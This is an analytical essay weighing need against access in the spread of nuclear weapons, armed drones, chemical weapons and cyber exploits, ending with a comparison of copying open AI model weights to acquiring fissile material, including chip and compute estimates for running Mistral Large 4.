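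Seventeen states pursued the bomb after 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying electricity. Ten had a nuclear energy programme at some point while pursuing it, but the energy programme came first in only five: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. The other five, France, South Africa, South Korea, Taiwan and North Korea, began building power reactors only after they had started weapons programmes. Some of the first five cases are doubtful. Iran had suspended construction of its reactor when it began its weapons programme during its war with Iraq. Argentina was the only one of the five with a reactor already running, and scholars dispute whether it wanted a bomb at all.

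Miller then used data from 1954 to 2000 to compare a country's chance of starting to pursue nuclear weapons in a given year with and without a nuclear energy programme. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if energy programmes had no effect.

| Definition of an energy programme | Yearly chance with one | Yearly chance without one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
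| A power reactor in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.70 |
| A power reactor in operation or under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% | 0.10 |

Under the wider definition, the chance is more than twice as high with an energy programme, as the access explanation predicts. But these percentages rest on very few events. The 0.17 per cent is a single start in 592 country-years with an operating reactor, and the 0.51 per cent is about four starts in 780 country-years.

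Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which alone might make a weapons programme more likely. Miller therefore ran nine regressions, combining three measures of energy programmes with three sets of controls. Energy programmes were associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in seven of them, but the effect was not statistically significant in any of the nine. The simplest model using the wider definition came closest to significance, but the effect shrank once he accounted for wealth and industry.

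So few states started nuclear weapons programs that a moderate effect of reactors could easily go undetected. Miller concedes that his tests have limited statistical power, but argues that a large positive effect should have produced large positive estimates, and most of his were small and negative.

Some of Miller's results are more favourable to the access explanation. In the model that controls for wealth and industry, countries with an energy programme, under the wider definition, had 40 per cent higher odds of starting a weapons programme. Countries with substantial industrial capacity had about seven times the odds of those without it. His findings are therefore evidence against power reactors as a cause of pursuit, but general industrial ability could still be a cause.

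Among states that sought the bomb, those with nuclear energy programmes were only slightly more likely to get it. Of the nine states that Miller counts as having an energy programme at the end of their weapons effort, four succeeded. Of the eight without one, three did. If he counts North Korea as having one, the success rates become 50 per cent and about 29 per cent, so reclassifying a single country can change the comparison a lot.

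### Why a reactor can hold a state back

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that it also makes a weapons programme easier to detect and more costly to continue, and that these effects roughly cancel the technical advantage.

A reactor is large and visible to intelligence agencies. It usually comes with international inspections, and its owner regularly buys equipment from foreign firms. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of states pursuing nuclear weapons. The agencies underestimated the weapons programme in about 15 per cent of cases where the state had a nuclear energy programme, compared with 52 per cent where it did not. But they were also much more likely to overestimate the weapons programmes of states with energy programmes, so they were more suspicious of these states without being more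 accurate overall. The United States also imposed sanctions on states with energy programmes in 29 per cent of the years in which they pursued the bomb, compared with 9 per cent for states without them.

In 1983 the Central Intelligence Agency found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and expected the country to need a large foreign reactor. Iraq was instead secretly acquiring enrichment technology, and it had no energy programme to draw attention to this.

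When a state depends on foreign suppliers, other governments can punish it once they discover its plans for a bomb. Most power reactors use enriched uranium, and when Miller wrote, thirty-one countries operated nuclear power stations but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most argued that Taiwan had to accept them, because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel.

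Sweden had even planned its energy programme in the late 1940s as a basis for weapons. By 1963, however, its nuclear officials had decided that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense. The United States would supply the fuel, keeping the price low to encourage this choice and requiring inspections. Sweden could no longer easily build a bomb without damaging its electricity plans. This gave it another reason for restraint, besides the easing of tensions and the expectation of American help that Debs and Monteiro stressed.

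Miller admits that Taiwan and Sweden are favourable cases for his argument, because both were allied to or friendly with the United States and so more likely to give in to it. Four other states got the bomb despite having energy programmes. France did so before Washington had a firm policy against the spread of nuclear weapons. South African leaders believed that sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons programme. The United States waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. Dependence on a foreign supplier restrained states only when the supplier was prepared to use it as leverage.

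### Agreements and reactors

Fuhrmann studied nuclear cooperation agreements and Miller studied nuclear energy programmes, so their seemingly contradictory findings can both be right. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power without ever starting to build a power reactor. These countries may have gained training and contacts but had no nuclear electricity supply to lose. Miller suggests that energy programmes attract more scrutiny and offer larger economic benefits than most cooperation agreements, so a state with reactors has more to fear from sanctions. On this reading, know-how can encourage a weapons programme, while a power industry that depends on foreign suppliers discourages it.

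The terms of supply also matter. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that research on the dangers of nuclear assistance has overlooked how suppliers used it as an inducement. After India's 1974 nuclear test, most major suppliers required recipients to join agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. Her case studies show that the offer of technology helped persuade governments to join these agreements, above all the NPT. Membership then gave them more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. It is hard to know how many of these states would otherwise have sought the bomb, since a government with no interest in one gives up little by promising not to build it.

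### The centrifuge

The restraints that Miller describes work best on a state that needs foreign equipment or fuel. In a study of gas centrifuges, Kemp examines what happens when a state needs neither. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a cylinder at roughly the speed of sound. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving gas nearer the centre with a little more uranium-235. Engineers pass this gas through one machine after another until it contains enough uranium-235.

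Kemp drew on the history of centrifuges in twenty countries and on formerly secret British and American government studies to argue that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge without help. The basic design dates from the 1960s and needs no materials that export controls could stop. A plant that uses it is also very hard to detect. Kemp told MIT News that technology had once been a real barrier, but that barrier slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary engineering and manufacturing tools improved.

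Some evidence makes centrifuges look harder to acquire. In his dissertation, Fuhrmann cites a 2005 technical review that found that eighteen countries had shown interest in the technology, but only about half had developed or obtained it. Some of the others may have lost interest rather than failed. Kemp's article lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently.

Most of those countries, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp thinks they were content to know that they could build one later. Many also had valuable economic and security ties with the United States and faced no threat serious enough to justify risking them. Nearly all states had also joined the NPT. He therefore wants policy to shift its focus from technology to motives.

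If Kemp is right about how widely states can make centrifuges, differences in access to them cannot explain much about which states build bombs today, and need must explain more. However, he also argues that states hold back partly because a weapons programme would put their trade and alliances at risk. Even a state with everything required for a bomb can depend on other states for much else that it values.

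### Competition among suppliers

A state that could eventually build its own nuclear equipment may still prefer to buy it. Eliza Gheorghe, in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), argues that the spread of nuclear weapons depends largely on how freely suppliers compete. Developing everything at home protects a state from outside interference, but it is expensive and may not be the most efficient route. She finds that the nuclear market played some part in the programmes of eight nuclear weapons states, though every state that got the bomb used more than one route.

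Sellers worry about losing customers to each other, so a buyer can get a better price, better equipment and, most importantly, weaker conditions on how it uses what it buys. Its choices grow quickly with the number of suppliers. With ten possible suppliers, it can choose 210 different groups of four to bid against one another. Even a buyer that negotiates with only one firm benefits, because the firm knows the buyer could go elsewhere.

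Great powers try to limit these sales, and Gheorghe argues that they succeed most when one of them dominates or when their rivalry is mild. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, about one every four years, when the United States and the Soviet Union were usually too hostile to cooperate. Two did between 1975 and 1990, about one every eight years, after relations had improved. In the 24 years from 1991 to 2014, when the United States was the only superpower, one state acquired the bomb and another gave it up.

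The decline fits her theory, but it also fits other explanations. The states that most wanted nuclear weapons may have built them early, leaving fewer that were determined to get them. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, made new weapons programmes less acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union also had the bomb before the free market in nuclear technology emerged in the 1950s, so competition among sellers cannot explain all seven early cases.

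Gheorghe assumes that states want nuclear weapons mainly for security, and asks how they get what they need once they have decided to pursue them. Her account is therefore compatible with Kemp's emphasis on motives. A determined state may finish sooner if controls are weak, and strong controls may delay it long enough for its government or circumstances to change.

She expects great powers to find cooperation harder as power spreads among more of them. Miller's figures on the reactor trade support part of her concern. By 2017 only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide were American exports, and Russia had become the dominant exporter, so the United States had less to withhold from other countries.

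### Libya and the Khan network

Libya had long been interested in the bomb and found several suppliers. The Soviet Union gave it civilian nuclear assistance from 1975 to 1986, a case that Fuhrmann's book *Atomic Assistance* examines, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary. Libya also bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network, which supplied sensitive equipment and materials between 1987 and 2002. Libya never built a weapon, and it agreed to give up its programme after that trade ended.

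Kemp blames Libya's lack of progress on its political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions. He considers basic centrifuges easy to make by modern standards, but says a state still has to know how to run a research and development programme. He thinks this may have held Iraq back too. According to Kroenig, Iraq tried and failed to enrich uranium by several methods between 1981 and 1991 before settling on one that used magnets to separate the isotopes. It spent billions of dollars without producing a bomb.

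Running the equipment also takes knowledge that is hard to put into a manual. Centrifuge rotors can spin out of control and crash, and engineers learn to prevent this through trial and error. Kroenig notes that when China supplied an enrichment plant to Pakistan, Chinese technicians stayed until it was fully working. He also cites Alexander Montgomery's objection that states without such experience would still struggle to build a bomb, even with foreign help.

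Iran and North Korea also bought from the Khan network, and their programmes went further than Libya's. North Korea tested its first device in 2006, but it had secretly built a plutonium reactor long before, and international inspectors concluded in the early 1990s that it had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The three buyers therefore had very different abilities when they approached the same seller. A list of purchases is a poor measure of access because it leaves out the people who would have to make the equipment work. It is still unknown whether better organisation would have given Libya a bomb, because its government abandoned the effort.

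### How much can the statistics explain?

Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, tested 31 variables that earlier researchers had identified as significant causes of the spread of nuclear weapons. He used extreme bounds analysis, which checks whether a variable's apparent effect holds across many different sets of other variables. He also used cross-validation, which fits a model to part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest, and random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

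Fewer than half of the 31 variables strongly explained which states had sought or acquired nuclear weapons, and even fewer improved predictions. Bell concluded that the statistical findings are more tentative than scholars usually recognise. This makes it harder to use them to choose between need and access as explanations. With so few cases, a coincidence in two or three countries can make a model fit the past well, and a real cause may fail Bell's tests.

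Another weakness of access variables is that researchers often measure a state's ability to build a bomb indirectly. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, found that some researchers assumed a state had enough nuclear engineers if it had run a research reactor for three years, and enough experts in explosives and electronics if it assembled cars and made radios or televisions. One widely used count of 48 capable states in 1992 was based on the assumption that any country could buy uranium. It classified North Korea as incapable, even though North Korea had already removed fuel containing plutonium from its reactor.

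Jo and Gartzke improved on these measures, but Sagan found strange results in their data too. In 2001 Trinidad and Tobago scored higher than North Korea, which tested a bomb five years later. South Africa did not qualify as fully capable, even though it had built six nuclear weapons and still held hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

If researchers call too many states capable, they exaggerate how many could have built a bomb and chose not to, which makes need look more important. If they miss states such as North Korea, they may underestimate how closely real ability is related to pursuit. Sagan's objection also weakens the finding that latent capacity hardly matters once a programme has begun, because the index does not require a state to have the enriched uranium or plutonium that every bomb needs.

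Sagan thinks that dividing the subject into supply and demand has drawn attention away from how each affects the other. Technical studies, for instance, estimate how quickly a state could build a bomb without considering how urgently its leaders want one. A government that feels more urgency can spend more and give the work priority, so its speed depends partly on its need. Access can also change what leaders want, as when India's nuclear scientists lobbied for a test, or what they are willing to risk, as in Sweden.

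## Did drones, chemical weapons and cyber tools spread for the same reasons?

Few states have tried to build nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the effects of need and access. Armed drones, chemical weapons and hacking software are cheaper, and states can buy or copy at least some of them. If access drives states to acquire such tools, all three should have spread widely once available, even to states that face no serious threat.

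### Armed drones and a new seller

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and used it to compare the effects of states' interests and capacity, which roughly correspond to need and access. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. Technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated ones.

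Jo and Gartzke found almost the reverse for nuclear weapons, where capacity mattered mainly at the start. The difference may arise because a state can begin with a simple drone and very little industry, so capacity matters only when it wants a better one.

The larger study, *Who's Prone to Drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), tracks which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. Until 2010, whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely both to pursue armed drones and to get them. The study attributes this change to China, which had begun exporting armed drones. It also finds that states seeking status were more likely to pursue them, so threats were not the only source of need.

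China's entry mattered because the United States, which had the most advanced drones, sold so few. *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020), by the same three researchers and reprinted in the magazine Majalla, blames this on the Missile Technology Control Regime. Members of this voluntary 1987 agreement generally avoid exporting missiles that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres, and the agreement treats large drones as missiles. China is not a member, and it says its exported drones fall just below the limits anyway. It also sets fewer conditions on their use than the United States, which required buyers to obey international law and could cut off spare parts if they did not.

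Only three countries had armed drones before 2011: the United States, Britain and Israel. Another 18 obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those eleven were non-democracies at the time of their first purchase. The United States sold armed drones only to France in those years. Non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in this period and, according to ThePrint's account of the study, over four times as likely to pursue them. These are separate estimates, but the gap between them suggests that Chinese sales both led more governments to seek armed drones and made them more likely to succeed.

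This is better evidence for access than anything in the nuclear record, because the supply changed at a known time and changed more for one group of countries than for another. If every government had come to want drones more, democracies should have acquired them faster too. A rival explanation is that the Arab uprisings, which also began in 2011, gave non-democracies in the Middle East new reasons to want armed drones just as China became willing to sell them. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt were among China's customers.

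American restrictions, which should have reduced access to drones, also created another supplier by giving Turkey a reason to build its own drones. Turkey started its drone industry after it was unable to import American models, according to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Uncrewed Military Systems*, and became one of the most sought-after producers in the world. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenia in 2020, and by March 2025 Turkey had taken over so much of the market that China's exports of large armed drones had declined, as the campaign group Drone Wars reported in *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025). Iranian drones had also reached the wars in Ethiopia, Sudan and, through Russia, Ukraine. Sellers have motives too, and an article in *Foreign Affairs* (2022) describes Turkey and Iran as using drone exports to extend their influence abroad.

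In 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the 1987 agreement so that it could export slower drones more easily. The Netherlands, Spain and Italy later armed their US-supplied drones. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, so their need for armed drones had grown along with their access, and it is hard to tell from their decisions which mattered more.

The number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023, while the number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91, according to Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict*. Easier access probably explains more of the second increase, since many armed groups already had enemies they wanted to attack. For states, need appears to be driving supply again. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed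 aerial vehicles*, which reviews the conflicts of 2025, finds that countries are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones at much higher rates because of current wars and because states want to refill or enlarge their arsenals.

### A poor man's atomic bomb?

American officials in the 1980s called chemical and biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb" and warned that they would spread quickly among developing countries. The phrase implies that a state seeks these weapons as a cheaper substitute when it cannot get nuclear weapons, and loses interest in them after it acquires nuclear weapons.

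Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, used yearly data on countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate how a state's chance of starting to pursue nuclear, biological or chemical weapons changed if it already had or was pursuing one of the other types. Before states had any of these weapons, the three types looked like complements. After accounting for wealth, alliances and treaties, a state that was pursuing chemical weapons was about 13 times as likely to start pursuing nuclear weapons as a state that was not. Once states had nuclear weapons, they became less interested in the other types and sometimes gave them up. Horowitz and Narang took this second result as support for the popular idea that chemical and biological weapons are a poor man's substitute for nuclear weapons.

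In *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi (2021) disputes both the data and the inference. Horowitz and Narang relied heavily on American government allegations and counted 33 states that had pursued chemical weapons and 31 that had possessed them. Poor Toulabi traced the allegations to their origins and found 17 and 18, though for a slightly different period (1946 to 2010). For biological weapons, he counted 10 states that pursued them and 6 that possessed them, while Horowitz and Narang had counted 16 and 11. Around half of the states accused of having programmes had never had one.

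Poor Toulabi objects to the inference because, in Horowitz and Narang's data, every state that acquired nuclear weapons already had chemical weapons by then. These states could not start pursuing weapons they already had, so the statistics made it look as if the bomb had satisfied their demand for chemical weapons. When he ran the same tests with his own data, having nuclear weapons no longer made a significant difference to whether a state started a chemical or biological programme. States with chemical weapons were still much more likely to start pursuing nuclear ones.

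One explanation is that some states want every powerful weapon they can get, because of their enemies or ambitions. Another is that the same laboratories and industries help states develop all of them. The tests support the second explanation less, because national wealth had no substantial effect on whether states pursued any of the three weapons. However, wealth is only a rough measure of what a state can make.

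Chemical weapons are also harder to obtain than their reputation suggests. Poor Toulabi notes that making more than laboratory quantities takes know-how, raw chemicals and machinery that are not readily available even in some advanced industrial countries. Rhodesia and South Africa managed with small programmes because they mainly wanted weapons for assassination and use against guerrillas. The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, employed 65,000 people at its peak. Only the Soviet and American biological programmes aimed to kill on the scale of nuclear weapons.

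Even so, many states with a chemical or biotechnology industry could produce such agents, and most of them never have. Of the up to 187 countries covered by the statistical tests, only about one in ten has possessed chemical weapons since the Second World War. No new state began to pursue them between the end of the 1980s and 2010, when Poor Toulabi's data end, even though chemical skills and industry hardly became rarer over that period. By 2010, only a handful of states still had a programme.

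Need explains more of this pattern. States that sought chemical weapons usually faced a rival that had them or had stronger conventional forces, and some faced serious unrest at home. Iraq used over 101,000 chemical munitions, first against Iran's larger army and later against civilians as well. Its officials described their biological weapons as a stopgap while they worked on a nuclear bomb, one case that fits the idea of a substitute.

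States ended their chemical weapons programmes for mostly political reasons too. South Africa's white minority government wound down its programme before majority rule, partly to keep the weapons from its successor. Libya gave up its chemical weapons in return for sanctions relief and better relations with the West. Several other states stopped when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1997. In Poor Toulabi's tests, members of the convention were about 90 per cent less likely to start a chemical weapons programme than non-members. The treaty may explain only part of this difference, because governments that do not want the weapons are the most willing to sign.

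### Cyber tools

An exploit is software that uses a flaw in another program to break into a computer. Unlike a drone or a shell, it can be copied exactly at almost no cost. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit that the United States National Security Agency had kept secret. Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the month before, but many organisations had not installed it.

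Operators from two other states used EternalBlue within about ten weeks, without having to find the flaw themselves. In May it helped spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, to British hospitals and many other organisations around the world. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June the NotPetya attack, which both governments attributed to the Russian military, also used the exploit. It began in Ukraine and spread to companies in many countries.

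WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked exploit, EternalBlue, with very different results. WannaCry brought in little money, and a security researcher halted it on the day it began to spread. NotPetya's operators first broke into the supplier of an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used, which gave them a route to their victims that EternalBlue could not have provided. The states behind the attacks already had experienced operators and enemies they wanted to harm. The leak made both attacks easier, but there is no sign that it led a state with no interest in cyber operations to start attacking.

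Max Smeets, a researcher at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, explains in his book *No Shortcuts* why a tool achieves so little by itself. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (2022), he says a military cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure. A published exploit supplies only one of the five. Someone still has to choose a target, learn how its network works, maintain the computers used in the attack and get permission to proceed. A review in Lawfare notes that the framework stresses human talent, which, unlike code, a state cannot download.

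Over 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, and at least a dozen more planned to when Smeets wrote. Yet only a few actively carry out cyber operations. Nakayama (2023), in a review of *No Shortcuts*, names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea as examples. There may be others that have avoided detection. Still, all five have serious rivals, and North Korea is poor and isolated. Money and trade with advanced economies are therefore poor predictors of which states carry out cyber operations, while hostility to other states seems a better one.

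In *Why NATO Countries Don't Share Cyber Weapons*, Smeets warns that states with new cyber commands should not expect much help from allies. Sharing an exploit carries a risk that selling aircraft does not, because the exploit may become useless once a target discovers it and fixes the flaw.

### What an innovation demands of its user

Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* offers a general explanation for such differences. His adoption-capacity theory holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires. The money required depends partly on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organisational change is how far an armed force must alter its recruitment, training and way of fighting. Forces that experiment and define their purpose broadly should find this easier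 than old forces devoted to one established task.

Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organizational change, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing, but militant groups had to change how they recruited and fought in order to use it, and newer groups adopted it more readily than long-established ones.

The theory fits cyber operations well. They are cheap compared with warships but require unusual people and procedures, which would explain why many states have a cyber command but few achieve much with it. Chinese armed drones cost more, but an air force can use them against insurgents without reorganising, so governments could adopt them quickly. The theory also generalises Kemp's remark that Libya could not manage a research programme, whatever equipment it bought.

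The theory is mainly about access, which it defines to include an organisation's habits as well as money and materials. It can explain why a state fails to use a technology it wants. It is much less useful for explaining why states that could make chemical weapons decided not to.

### The limits of imitation

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that latecomers have largely lost their advantage in developing advanced weapons. Scholars of international relations have long attributed this advantage to latecomers' ability to copy what the leaders spent years inventing. Germany built battleships comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought* before the First World War, but China has struggled to produce jet fighters that rival American ones, despite globalised trade and, reportedly, stolen designs.

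Gilli and Gilli argue that modern weapons are hard to copy because they are so complex. Thousands of parts have to work together, and a tiny fault in one of them can ruin a mission. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines. A jet fighter runs on millions of lines, and at that rate each million would contain 5,900 defects. Engineers learn to anticipate and fix such faults by working on large projects, and stolen drawings do not contain that experience. They therefore argued in The Washington Post that American officials need not worry quite so much about Chinese espionage.

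States can sometimes buy weapons they cannot copy. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade, and the Chinese and Turkish drone sales show how much that omission matters. The article also argues that some nonproliferation treaties exist because technical barriers are too low to stop weapons from spreading.

The war in Ukraine supports Gilli and Gilli's argument for the drones that are most like aircraft. A 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes between military, commercial and kamikaze drones (which destroy themselves when they hit the target). It found that Ukraine had tried to match Russia's military drones in number and quality but could not fully close the gap, because military drones rely on technology made specifically for armed forces. Ukraine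 faced this technical obstacle even though its motive was as strong as any state's could be.

Small drones are much stronger evidence against the view that complexity protects the leading powers. In 2016 Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted in *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* that drones would not play a decisive role in wars between states, since air defences could shoot them down. But in *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield* (2025), Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Joshua Schwartz described Ukrainian and Israeli operations as a turning point that showed the growing power of cheap, AI-enabled systems against traditional military equipment. Ukraine destroyed Russian bombers without having to copy them, so Gilli and Gilli could be right that complex weapons are hard to copy and still overestimate how much that protects the states that own them.

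Some of the supporting technology has also become easier to obtain. In an earlier article, Gilli and Gilli listed infrastructure among the obstacles to the spread of drones. According to a March 2026 report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, only large drones could once use fast satellite links, because the antennas were big and the satellites had limited capacity. Networks such as Starlink now provide affordable connections through fairly compact terminals.

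But cheap drones are physical goods, and Ukraine needs millions of them. Robert Tollast's *Drones: Decoupling Supply Chains from China* (2025) reports that Chinese flight controllers, motors and sensors are everywhere, and that China dominates production of the permanent magnets inside the motors. China has also tightened its export controls, particularly towards Ukraine, while production elsewhere is emerging only slowly, according to Tollast. Even when anyone can copy a drone's design, every user may therefore still depend on China for the parts.

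### From the easiest to copy to the hardest

| Capability | How a state can get it | What it still has to supply | Extent of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published cyber exploit | Copies a file | Skilled operators, targets and organisation | Over 40 cyber commands, but few active states |
| Small drone | Assembles commercial parts | Motors, magnets, pilots and new tactics | Ukraine alone plans to buy millions |
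| Chemical weapon | Makes it from industrial chemicals | Production plant, a means of delivery and readiness to defy a ban | 18 possessors since 1946, a handful by 2010 |
| Large armed drone | Usually buys it | Money, and often a seller's continued support | 3 states before 2011, 18 more by 2019 |
| Nuclear weapon | Mostly builds it at home | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and safety from attack | 10 states |

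The order is approximate, since a crude chemical weapon is easier to make than a large drone but harder to buy. Even so, ease of copying does not predict which capabilities spread furthest. Large drones spread while chemical weapons lost users, the opposite of what the order would predict.

Once China began selling armed drones, governments could own them without facing a threat grave enough to justify years of development, so ownership became weaker evidence of need. Motive still helped determine which states pursued drones, and it seems to matter even more for cyber operations, where the states that act are those with serious rivals and the patience to train people.

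The decision rule from the first section explains why drones and chemical weapons spread differently. Many governments valued armed drones at least moderately, for fighting insurgents or for prestige, so better access led them to acquire drones. Most had come to see chemical weapons as useless or harmful to their own interests, and would not have acquired them even with better access.

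## How does copying an AI model differ from acquiring a weapon?

A model's weights are a file, so a state can copy them exactly, and almost as easily as a published exploit. To run them, the state also needs specialised chips, which it has to buy, rent or make. The table compares weights with the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb, and with a finished nuclear weapon.

| | Model weights | Fissile material | Finished nuclear weapon |
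|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a second copy | Storage and network time | Another round of enrichment or reprocessing | More fissile material and another assembly |
| Signs of a transfer | Unusual network traffic, if anyone is watching | A shortfall in the stock, and radiation | A missing weapon |
| Reversing a transfer | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | The recipient can return it | The recipient can return or dismantle it |
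| What the original owner loses | Being the only holder | The material | The weapon |
| Loss of value | Better models overtake it within months | Very slow | Slow, if the owner maintains it |

Nuclear inspectors can look for theft by measuring how much material is left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never find out. Deletion is just as hard to check. Ukraine had no nuclear weapons after the last ones left the country in 1996, but a state that deleted a model in front of inspectors could keep another copy on a drive.

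Model weights don't decay, but they lose value much faster than plutonium does because newer models outperform them. The French developer Mistral (2025) released Large 3 in December 2025 and deprecated it at the end of October 2026, advising customers to use Large 4 instead. Anyone who had downloaded Large 3 could keep using it, and it worked as well as before. Nobody can patch a model on someone else's machine, whereas the EternalBlue exploit stopped working on computers whose owners installed Microsoft's fix.

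In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) see an AI model's gradual loss of value as a basic difference from nuclear weapons. They argue that even the oldest nuclear weapon changes a state's position in the world, while the usefulness of AI depends on how well it performs.

### Copying a trillion-parameter model

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that anyone can now download them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training.

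If each parameter takes up one byte, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries one billion bits per second would transfer it in about 2.3 hours. Mistral also offers a compressed version that stores most parameters in four bits. Lautier's *Mistral Large 4* puts that file at about 610 gigabytes, which would take 81 minutes on the same connection. Real transfers are often slower, but they take hours or days, while a state needs years to enrich uranium for a bomb.

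The model then has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it contains many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). About 52 billion of its parameters are active at a time, but it may need any of its parameters for the next token, so all of them have to be in memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the amount of computation depends on the number of active parameters, while the amount of memory depends on the total number.

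Spheron, a company that rents out chips, estimates the memory a model needs by adding 5 per cent to the size of its weights for overhead, plus some room for the text the model is working on. At one byte per parameter, Large 4 needs about 1,100 gigabytes before adding room for text. An Nvidia B200, an advanced data-centre chip, has 192 gigabytes, so six would be just enough and eight would leave memory to spare. The four-bit version needs about 640 gigabytes, or four chips. These estimates agree with Mistral's own figure of four to eight B200 or B300 chips, reported in Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*.

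Most households could not afford even four such chips, but a government or a medium-sized company could. Lautier notes that other people have compressed the model further, to as little as 233 gigabytes, which would fit on an expensive desktop computer. Nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the model loses when it is compressed this way.

### What the copy saves

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token. Two produce the model's prediction, and four work out how to adjust the weights.

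Motif Technologies trained a smaller mixture-of-experts model on 12.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *Motif 3* (2026). If Mistral trained Large 4 on the same number, the estimate is 6 × 52 billion × 12.5 trillion, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ operations.

Mistral says it trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end* reports. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 40 per cent of its rated speed at 16-bit precision, the training run would take about 12 days. The same run would take about 31 years on four chips, which are enough to hold the compressed model.

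Both estimated times would double if Mistral used twice as many tokens. They also exclude experiments, failed runs, data preparation and the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training. Between the preview and the release alone, Mistral spent three weeks on reinforcement learning, longer than the estimated time for all of pre-training. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the benefit of this work without repeating it.

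Running the model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 104 billion operations. Chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than in training, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. The table assumes that each chip performs 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a quarter of its training speed. An agent here is an AI system that works through a long task on its own.

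| Use | Assumption | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Load the four-bit version | 610 gigabytes plus 5 per cent | 4 |
| Serve ten million people | 10,000 tokens each per day, spread evenly | About 480 |
| Run 100,000 agents without a break | 50 tokens per second each | About 2,100 |
| Pre-train the model in 12 days | 12.5 trillion tokens | 3,800 |

The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, and a real service would need spare chips for busy hours. But a state that wants many agents needs over half as many chips as Mistral used to train the model. In about 87 days, running those agents would take as many operations as pre-training is estimated to have taken.

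In the decision rule from the first section, publishing the weights reduces C, the cost of the project, to little more than the cost of a few chips and the people to run them if the project is small. A ministry that wants a private system for a few hundred analysts may find this cheap enough even if it has no great need for one. A government that wants to serve a whole population would still have to pay most of the cost.

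### Open release and theft

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to spread its abilities, and developers have commercial reasons to do it. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that customers had trouble getting closed models for cyber defence, and that Mistral could offer them one they own. His colleague Pierre Stock added that cutting off access is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet. This difficulty is much of the appeal for a state worried about depending on a foreign supplier.

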